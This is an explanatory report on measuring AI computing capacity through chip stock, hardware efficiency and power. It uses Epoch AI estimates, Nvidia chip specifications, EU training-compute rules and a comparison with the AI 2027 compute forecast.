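# Measuring the scale of AI computing by chip stock, hardware efficiency and power

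## What the three gauges measure and how they fit together

AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and the amount of computing those chips can do is a common measure of the AI industry's size. Developers use the chips for training, in which a program adjusts a model's numerical parameters as it works through a large body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to queries. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or close relatives such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Thousands of them sit together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity and removes their heat.

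Analysts use three gauges to measure the scale of AI computing. Compute stock is the combined rated speed, in operations per second, of all AI chips delivered or installed up to a given date. Hardware efficiency is that speed per watt or per dollar. Power is the electricity that the chips and the buildings that house them need. In principle, any two of the gauges can be used to calculate the third, but published figures often cover different equipment, dates or kinds of operation, which makes the result wrong.

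### Speeds, quantities and stocks

An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Operations per second measures a chip's speed, while a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers that may have fractional parts, and FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, which chip makers tend to write as FLOPS. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second needs a little under twelve days to perform 10²¹ operations.

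The same distinction applies to electricity. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy used in an hour at a rate of one watt. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for a full day uses 2.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Megawatts alone don't give the energy used by a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasted.

Most published power figures for data centres describe capacity, the most a site could draw, and actual consumption is usually lower. One example is the ranking in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles much of the open data in this field. For the AI data centres it tracks, Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

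Additions, the flow into the compute stock, are the computing speed of the chips delivered in one period. The stock is the sum of past additions minus retirements. If additions double every year, the latest year's deliveries make up about half of the stock and the latest two years' about three quarters. Old chips are therefore a small share of the stock, which is why Epoch AI can leave retirements out of its running total and expect only a small error. The stock keeps growing even when additions level off, as in a year of flat chip sales.

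*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia, AMD and Google's additions to the chip stock by dividing revenue or spending by the price of a chip. This method counts chips that makers have produced or sold, including some that don't yet have a building to go into.

### The two identities

Two formulas tie these measures together:

> compute capacity = IT power × operations per second per watt
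>
> training compute = capacity used × time × utilisation

IT power is the power capacity that a site's servers and network need, excluding cooling. Utilisation is the share of rated speed that a workload achieves.

The first identity rearranges the definition of hardware efficiency. It is exact as long as the efficiency and power figures count the same watts. The second matters in European regulation because the EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that carry extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may estimate training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak theoretical speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. N × H is the "capacity used" of the second identity. It covers only the chips that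 work on the model in question, since a large site may be running several jobs for several customers.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips lose time because their memory limits how fast data can move, and because some calculations have to wait for the results of others.

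Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data. For each training token (a word fragment), a language model performs about two operations per parameter to produce its output and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. According to Erben and colleagues, this method and the hardware-based one usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check the second identity, if the developer has disclosed the size of the model and of its training data.

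### A worked example

For example, a site might have 100,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each chip needs 1 kilowatt (kW) of IT power, which covers the chip itself and its share of the server and the network. The site's compute capacity is then 10²⁰ operations per second and its IT power is 100 MW. Dividing compute capacity by IT power gives a hardware efficiency of 10¹² operations per second per watt.

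A developer now trains one model on the whole site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

> 10²⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

At full draw, the servers and network use 100 MW × 2,400 hours = 240 GWh over the same period. This calculation leaves out the 40% utilisation figure because utilisation compares achieved speed with rated speed, and a processor still draws power while waiting for data. Utilisation does not measure how much power it draws.

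If the operator replaces the chips with new ones that run twice as fast and still need 1 kW each, capacity doubles to 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Training compute over the same 100 days at the same utilisation also doubles, to about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but the power gauge stays at 100 MW of IT power and energy use stays at 240 GWh. The operator could instead have bought half as many of the new chips, keeping the old capacity and halving IT power to 50 MW.

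### What counts as an operation

Real chips have several rated speeds, not just one as in the example, because speed depends on the number format (how many bits represent each number). Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Nvidia (2022) said that the new 8-bit format in its H100 chip halved data storage needs and doubled throughput compared with 16-bit formats.

A second doubling comes from sparsity, a technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the hardware can skip them. On its H100 data sheet Nvidia prints 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high. The resulting ratings for one and the same chip, in trillions of operations per second, are:

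| | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The figure 1,979 appears twice with different meanings, so it is ambiguous without a label. The left-hand column is the relevant one for most purposes. Epoch AI says in its *Methodology* that, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

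Chips have higher speed ratings in less precise number formats, but some training becomes unstable in those formats, and then the higher rating is of no use to the developer.

The chip's rating and the utilisation figure also have to refer to the same number format. An example in the European Commission's guidelines concerns a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With the 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, the formula gives roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Using the 8-bit rating, which is twice as high, and keeping the 50% would wrongly double the result, because a utilisation of 50% against the 16-bit rating is 25% against the 8-bit one.

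To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

> H100e = 8-bit rated speed without sparsity ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The count depends heavily on the number format used for the rating. The example site's 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, amount to about 50,500 H100e if that is an 8-bit rating, or about 101,000 if it is a 16-bit rating and the chips run twice as fast with 8 bits.

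H100e measures only the rated speed of chips, which is why Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out the other factors that determine how much work a chip does. It also leaves out power consumption, so two sites with the same H100e can use very different amounts of electricity.

Epoch AI measures efficiency per dollar in another unit, the bit-operation, which weights each operation by its number of bits. One 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. Since halving the bits usually doubles the speed, this weighting removes most of the effect of the number format, but few people outside the field will recognise the unit.

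### From chip power to facility power

Figures in watts, like figures in operations, need a label that specifies what they cover. The figure on a chip's data sheet is its thermal design power (TDP), roughly the highest power that the chip can draw continuously. It is a ceiling on the chip's consumption, not a measurement of it. Nvidia specifies up to 700 watts for the fastest version of the H100. TDP covers only the chip, so it excludes the ordinary processors, storage and fans in the same server, the network that links the servers, and the building's cooling.

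Epoch AI gets from the chip to the whole building in three multiplications, with factors for current Nvidia systems at peak operation:

> chip power × 1.53 = server power
>
> server power × 1.14 = IT power
>
> IT power × 1.4 = facility power

The product is 2.44, so chips account for about 41% of such a building's peak power demand. At the example site, with its 100 MW of IT power, the chips would have a combined TDP of about 57 MW, the servers would need 88 MW and the facility 140 MW. All four figures correctly describe the same site, so a news report can call it "a 140-megawatt data centre" while a database lists it at 100 MW.

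The last factor is power-usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power. It is always at least 1, and the excess over 1 represents cooling and electrical losses. Ordinary PUE compares the energy that a facility and its IT equipment consume over some period, often a year. Peak PUE, used in the chain above, compares their power capacities and tends to be a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's estimates use a default peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Using 1.2 instead of 1.4 lowers the total multiplier from chip to facility power from 2.44 to about 2.1.

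PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the IT equipment uses its electricity, so a building full of obsolete chips can have an excellent PUE. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that the line between IT and cooling is also a little arbitrary. Nvidia's own H100 servers contain twelve fan modules, whose consumption counts as IT power because they sit behind the server's electricity meter.

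The other factors vary too. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips with a combined TDP of 5.6 kW and has a power rating of 10.2 kW, a ratio of 1.82. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older dataset of computing clusters, uses this ratio to account for everything around the chips. The ratio for the newer systems is much lower, at 1.53. Measured efficiency changes by the same factor depending on which power figure is used. An H100 delivers about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt of TDP, but about 1.6 trillion per watt of server power. Both figures are correct, but the first identity uses IT power, so its efficiency figure must include servers and network.

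IT power leaves out cooling and losses, so it understates how much power the grid must supply. Facility power includes them and is the figure that matters to an electricity company. It doesn't measure how much computing that electricity supports, which depends on the chips.

All of these figures are still capacities. To find out how much power servers actually draw, Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements on an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from a commercial operator that had trained models on one or more such servers. Even during computationally intensive training, average draw was no more than 76% of the 10.2 kW rating. Estimates that assumed servers draw their rated power were off by 27–37%, while a statistical model they fitted to the measurements was off by about 11%.

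*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak of 8.4 kW for such a server, or 82% of its rating. The figure comes from the same Brookhaven measurements, so it is not independent confirmation, and all of the evidence concerns a single generation of hardware. The figures are consistent, though, since the peak is above the average, as it should be, and both are well below the rating.

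At 76% of full draw, the 100-day run in the example would use about 182 GWh instead of 240. The whole facility's energy use is that figure multiplied by ordinary PUE, because cooling does not run at its hottest-afternoon level for all 100 days.

Operators cannot build for the average power draw, even though it is below the rating. In a large training run, thousands of chips speed up and pause together, so their peaks coincide. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel and colleagues, who found about 3% spare power capacity in training clusters at commercial data centres and about 21% in inference clusters, where servers tend to peak at different times.

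### Combining growth rates

Because the identities are products, growth factors multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters, found that the number of chips in the leading clusters and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together they made performance grow about 2.5-fold a year, whereas adding the two percentages would give 2.2-fold. Power doubled each year, so the first identity implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.25 a year. This is close to the factor of 1.26 that Epoch AI reports for operations per second per watt.

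The match is to be expected because all these factors come from one research project, which used 16-bit speeds throughout and calculated the power of each cluster from the TDP of its chips. Figures that share a boundary, a date and a number format have to agree in this way. Deriving one growth factor from two others can give a wrong result when those two come from different sources.

Mixing number formats causes the largest errors. Nvidia's table of H100 speeds lists a 6.4-fold gain over the preceding chip, the A100, by comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed. The gain is 3.2-fold when both chips are measured at 16 bits or both with 8-bit integers. Dividing the growth in 16-bit compute by the mixed-format growth in efficiency would make the growth in power look half as large as it was.

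The ratio of facility power to IT power can also change over time. If an operator doubles its IT power while better cooling lowers its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, its facility power grows only 1.7-fold. Dates matter too, because computing grows so fast. Epoch AI assumes a lag of three months between the sale of a chip and its deployment. With stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the total for chips sold by December would exceed the total for chips in operation that month by about 25%, even if both counts were perfect.

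Deriving one gauge from another also requires care because the published figure may itself be derived. Where the chips at a site are unknown, Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power from visible cooling equipment or other evidence, infers the likely type of chip from the owner and the date, and divides the IT power by the power per chip to get the number of chips. The compute figure for such a site therefore comes from the first identity, and checking it against the site's power would be circular. In the chip sales data, Epoch AI does the reverse and calculates power from the number of chips and their TDP.

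Each gauge has its own evidence. The evidence for efficiency comes mostly from manufacturers' specifications, which Epoch AI has collected for more than 180 AI chips. The evidence for stock and power is more indirect.

| Gauge | Unit | Question it answers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | Operations per second, or H100e | How much computing speed exists? | Chip companies' revenue, divided by estimated prices |
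| Hardware efficiency | Operations per second per watt (or per dollar) | How much speed does each watt or dollar buy? | Makers' data sheets, with price reports for the per-dollar version |
| Power | Megawatts or gigawatts, of IT or facility power | How much electricity can the computing draw? | Satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company statements |

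## The world's stock of AI chips, estimated from sales

Most chip makers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the world total, mostly by dividing revenue by price. It makes a separate estimate for each maker, quarter and type of chip, then adds them up in H100e. Its database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon.

### From revenue to H100e

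Nvidia is the largest seller and discloses the most about its sales. Its revenue from AI computing hardware was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts the 1–5% that it attributes to software and cloud services, and leaves out networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. It then divides the rest among chip types, relying mostly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors. For instance, they said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter.

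Prices are harder to find because Nvidia has no public price list for these chips. Epoch AI estimates price ranges from press and analyst figures. For Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and the similar H200, its range is $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. For Blackwell chips in their usual servers, its range is $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the later B300.

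Many reported prices are for complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. The premium is 38% for an eight-chip H100 server, by one estimate. Nvidia earns this premium only on the complete servers it sells itself, and most buyers seem to get theirs from other companies, such as Dell. Epoch AI does not model the server market, but makes its price ranges wide enough to cover the resulting uncertainty.

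The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price. The revenue model attributes about $126 billion in total revenue to Hopper chips, which works out to 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67, and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, as 0.15. Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales lists 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, they cost about $23 billion, and they account for 1.37 million H100e, over a third of the computing speed added by all six makers' chips that quarter.

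Chips differ so much in speed that a change in the mix of models sold can change total computing power even when the number of chips stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined speed grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the mix shifted to more powerful models.

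### Makers that publish less

Google kept its TPUs for itself until recently, so their number can't be estimated from Google's sales revenue. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip designer that oversees their production and reports its own revenue from AI chips. That revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and Broadcom's managers have said that roughly 65% of it comes from custom processors such as the TPU. Epoch AI subtracts other customers' spending and estimates that Google spent about $12 billion.

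Epoch AI also estimates the price of a TPU, by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the manufacturing cost of the parts. The margin is probably around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. The company has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI guesses the split for most other periods. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines analysts' estimates of units, which for 2025 range from 200,000 (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm). It prefers the high end because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and puts the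 year's output at 530,000 H100e. Cambricon publishes unit sales, and the roughly 110,000 AI chips it sold in 2025 amount to about 29,000 H100e.

Of all the chip makers, Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon, and its estimate for Amazon also had the largest known error. In January 2026, You and colleagues had no sales figure from the company. They estimated that two large data centres built for the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips. That gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", well below the bottom of that range.

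The weak point had been the assumption that the two sites held half of the chips. Epoch AI now estimates that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, nearly three quarters of Amazon's total. Amazon's announcement resolves most of the uncertainty about Trainium2, though it leaves unclear whether "landed" means delivered or running. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the newer Trainium3, which Epoch AI leaves out for lack of evidence, or about the older chips, for which the estimates for 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million.

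### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can, and most span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The width varies by chip. The interval for Hopper sales in the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000 chips, while the interval for the new TPUv7 a year later is 24,000 to 78,000. The table gives no interval for Trainium2.

The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, and they can be checked against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his 6 million are 3 million chips as others count them. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15% too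 low. The errors don't cancel because each Blackwell chip counts 2.5 times as much as a Hopper chip. Huang's numbers come to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million.

The Hopper estimate matches Huang's figure partly because it was adjusted to do so, which makes Blackwell the better test of the method. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a bug in the Nvidia code had made prices too high for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the number of Hopper chips above Huang's figure, so Epoch's staff raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had been.

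Revisions also indicate the size of the errors. In late January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves to new TPU models. This raised the estimated speed of all TPUs by 36%, although the number of chips rose by only 5%. By the table's figures, the change added about 0.8 million H100e. Two months later, a cut in the estimated number of Trainium2 chips removed about 0.7 million. The total barely changed because these two large corrections happened to nearly cancel out.

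Summing over many makers reduces the relative error as long as the errors are independent. A wrong price for the B300, however, biases the estimates in the same direction for every quarter in which Nvidia sells that chip. The intervals also can't account for a mistaken assumption, as the Trainium2 case showed. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* for a related dataset on chip components that errors in the chip counts carry over into anything calculated from them.

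### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It believes these together make up less than 10% of the world's stock, though it describes its research on them as fairly shallow. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI also omits gaming GPUs, which can run small AI models, but Nvidia earns close to 90% of its revenue from data centres.

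The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the others, so older chips are missing too. On the other hand, the count still includes retired chips. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be gone. But even if owners had scrapped every chip in the table that was sold in 2022 and 2023, the total would fall by only 1.6 million H100e, about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025.

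The count also includes delivered chips that are not yet running, which are a bigger problem. Of the 16.5 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025, 3.9 million (24%) were sold in the latest quarter. If there were a three-month lag between sale and installation, none of these would have been running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for such a delay when it estimates OpenAI's share of the chips, but the world total includes no such adjustment.

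### The stock from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI launched the database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total was then more than 15 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. The upward revision for TPUs came three weeks later. In the following table, the totals up to September 2025 are sums of the central estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly data from the end of January 2026. Those data predate the cut in Trainium2 chips, which would lower the September figure to about 16 million.

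| Date | Stock (million H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | Sum of quarterly estimates |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | Sum of quarterly estimates |
| End of March 2025 | 9.6 | Sum of quarterly estimates |
| End of September 2025 | 16.5 | Sum of quarterly estimates |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | Later published total |
| End of September 2026 | about 40 | Extrapolation |

The total of about 20 million comes from Epoch AI's current description of its method, which also gives sales of over 10 million in 2025 alone. The last row is an extrapolation that assumes quarterly additions have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since 2024. Additions would then rise from 13 million H100e in 2025 to about 32 million in 2026, with about 21 million of those sold by the end of September.

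Two more recent figures suggest that this is about right. TPU shipments were 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the 0.8 million in the table for the same quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which gives 24 November 2026 as the date of the sales database's latest update, also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that refers to the stock over the same twelve months, it implies about 42 million. The estimate is still quite uncertain, since a single slow quarter for Nvidia would lower the total by a few million.

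### A doubling every 7 months or every 9 months

In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that total available computing capacity had grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. In October 2026 it wrote that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. Despite this wording, the two rates do not describe the stock and the additions respectively, and growth did not slow sharply during 2026.

The January and October rates both measure growth in the number of chips sold each quarter, although the wording of the January rate suggests otherwise. For the January rate, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the number of H100e sold in each quarter and got a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, or a doubling every 6 to 8 months. The two rates cover different periods, as the January trend includes the surge in 2023 and the October trend starts after it. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions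 grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Most of the apparent slowdown between the two publications had taken place by early 2024, and the slower rate was already present in the January table. Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. The same kind of fit, restricted to the seven quarters from January 2024 to September 2025, gives growth of about 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling about every eight months.

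The published rate of 3.3 is less certain than its interval suggests. A fit to the 14 quarters from April 2022 to September 2025 gives about 3.9. Including the incomplete quarters at either end of the table lowers it to 3.4, mainly because Nvidia's data for the last quarter of 2025 stop in October. Epoch AI probably included those quarters, since 3.4 is close to its published rate.

Another distortion raises the growth rate, because the data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, which makes sales appear to jump. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the chips at that point. But measured in H100e, they account for 25% of the total for the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's own table. Counting only Nvidia and Google, growth over the 14 quarters was about 3.6-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold.

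Neither rate directly describes the stock, which can go on growing faster than additions for some time after additions slow down. A simple series shows this. Suppose that additions grow 6-fold in one year and 2.5-fold in each year after that:

| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0-fold | 7 | 7.0-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
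| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |

The stock grows each year by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of new additions to the old stock. After a surge in sales, this ratio is high because the old stock is small compared with annual sales. In year 3 the ratio is 15 ÷ 7, or 2.1, so the stock grows 3.1-fold. As the stock catches up with sales, the ratio falls towards 1.5 and the stock's annual growth falls towards 2.5-fold. In year 5 the stock would grow 2.6-fold.

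Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing speed was 2.7 times that of 2024. This is consistent with the quarterly table. Additions in 2024 were 5.3 million H100e, and 2.7 times that is about 14 million. Adding this to the 6.9 million already installed gives a stock of about 21 million. Tripling in a year means doubling every 7.6 months, so "every 7 months" was nearly right for the stock in 2025, even though it came from a fit to a different quantity over a different period. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's doubling time will lengthen towards 9 months.

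Growth was slower over a longer period. An earlier Epoch AI estimate did track the cumulative total, though only for Nvidia chips, and found that it had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, doubling about every 10 months.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions have slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may be due to a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not yet booked any revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

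### A forecast from April 2025

Later estimates can be compared with a forecast in the same unit from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In its supplement on computing, Romeo Dean put the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected it to grow about 2.25-fold a year, to around 100 million by the end of 2027. Compounding his growth rate gives the values in between.

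| Date | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Later estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 |
| December 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| September 2026 | 34 | about 40 (extrapolated) |
| December 2027 | around 100 | |

The forecast has been good so far, and if anything a little low. The gap at the end of 2025 is about 10%, which is no larger than the error in the count. The larger gap in September 2026 depends on the extrapolation. Dean and Epoch AI may define an H100e differently, but this probably matters little because, as Epoch AI points out, chips with higher rated speeds in one number format tend to have higher rated speeds in others.

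That period was fairly easy to predict, however, because the main source of 2025's growth was already on sale when Dean wrote. Blackwell chips supplied about half of all additions in the first quarter of that year. Growth in 2027 is harder to predict because it depends on Rubin chips and on whether buyers can find enough buildings and electricity for the chips they buy.

The forecast still looks likely, because the stock keeps rising even if additions stop growing. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock would pass 100 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027. If they stop growing at the end of 2026, at the extrapolated level of about 11 million H100e a quarter, the stock would still reach about 97 million by the end of 2027.

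## Successive chip generations and the measurement of hardware efficiency

The compute stock grows faster than the number of chips because each new generation is faster than the one before. Newer chips also draw more power and cost more, so hardware efficiency has improved much less than speed. The size of this gap depends on the number format, and switching formats can change it by more than a new hardware generation does.

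### Specifications from the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's AI chips since 2020 belong to four generations: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200 and the upgraded B300) and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. The table gives the makers' rated speeds for these chips and Google's TPUv7, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, in terabytes (TB).

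| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TDP (watts) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integers) | 1,248 (integers) | 400 | 2.0 | about $12,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 700 | 3.35 | $26,000 in 2025 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 8 | about $37,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,400 | 8 | about $43,000 |
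| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800–2,300 (analysts' reports) | 22 | |
| TPUv7 | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | | 7.4 | about $12,000 |

The prices are Epoch AI's estimates or are calculated from them. The TPU price is roughly what Google pays its suppliers, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large margin, so the price column makes the TPU look cheaper against Nvidia's chips than a like-for-like comparison would.

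Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in several versions. The table shows the ones in its GB200 and GB300 systems, which link 72 chips in a single rack. Another version of the B200, for eight-chip servers, is 10% slower but has a TDP of only 1,000 watts, which makes it about 8% more efficient. A chip's rated efficiency therefore depends partly on the power limit the maker sets.

Rubin's row is the least certain, mainly because of its power figure. Its 4-bit speed also depends on which rating is used. The table uses the training rating of 35,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia advertises 50,000, but that rating is for inference and relies on compressing data in hardware.

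### How much of the gain comes from fewer bits

Dividing speed by TDP gives rated efficiency, here in trillions of operations per second per watt:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| H100 | 1.41 | 2.83 | |
| B200 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

At 16 bits, the B300 performs 2.3 times as many operations per watt as the A100, a gain of 18% a year over five years. Comparing the A100 at 16 bits with the B300 at 4 bits gives a 13.7-fold gain, or 69% a year. The change of format alone contributes a factor of 6, which is about two thirds of the 13.7-fold gain when measured in doublings.

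The change in efficiency from one chip to the next can depend on numerical precision, and the step from the B200 to the B300 is an extreme case. Nvidia raised the power limit by 17% but did not change the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, so the B300 is less efficient than the B200 except at 4 bits. If the power reports are right, Rubin's gains also vary with precision. It is about as efficient as Blackwell at 16 bits but two to three times as efficient as the B300 at 8 bits.

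Many trained models can run at 4 bits, so using fewer bits makes inference more efficient even where it doesn't help training. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Later improvements will have to come from doing the same arithmetic with less electricity, where progress has been slower.

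### Long-run trends per watt

The usual source for longer-term trends is the chip database in Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, which includes every chip used to train a notable model and others clearly made for that purpose.

The best-known trend from this research is the 40% yearly improvement in energy efficiency. It first appeared in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives it as the current rate. The 2024 note compares leading chips in 16-bit format, so changes in number format don't affect the trend, but it gives neither a fitting method nor an uncertainty interval. The rate describes the best chips, not the average chip in use. For example, Meta's in-house MTIA, one of the two leaders in 2024, performs up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100,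 but few data centres outside Meta have it.

Epoch AI's figures for the growth of hardware efficiency are not fully consistent. Its 2026 overview gives both a rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but at 40% a year efficiency doubles in 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling time is only 29% a year. The slower figure may come from Epoch AI's older study *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. The overview also reports that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, or about 32% growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the efficiency of whole clusters grew 34% a year, almost entirely because operators adopted more efficient chips.

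A range of 25% to 40% annual growth in efficiency is therefore safer than the single figure. Over five years, efficiency would roughly triple at 25% a year and grow 5.4-fold at 40%.

### Performance per dollar

The current estimate of growth in performance per dollar is 49% a year, and its method is much better documented. For each of the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these values. Resampling the data gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) expresses the same rate as a doubling every 1.7 years.

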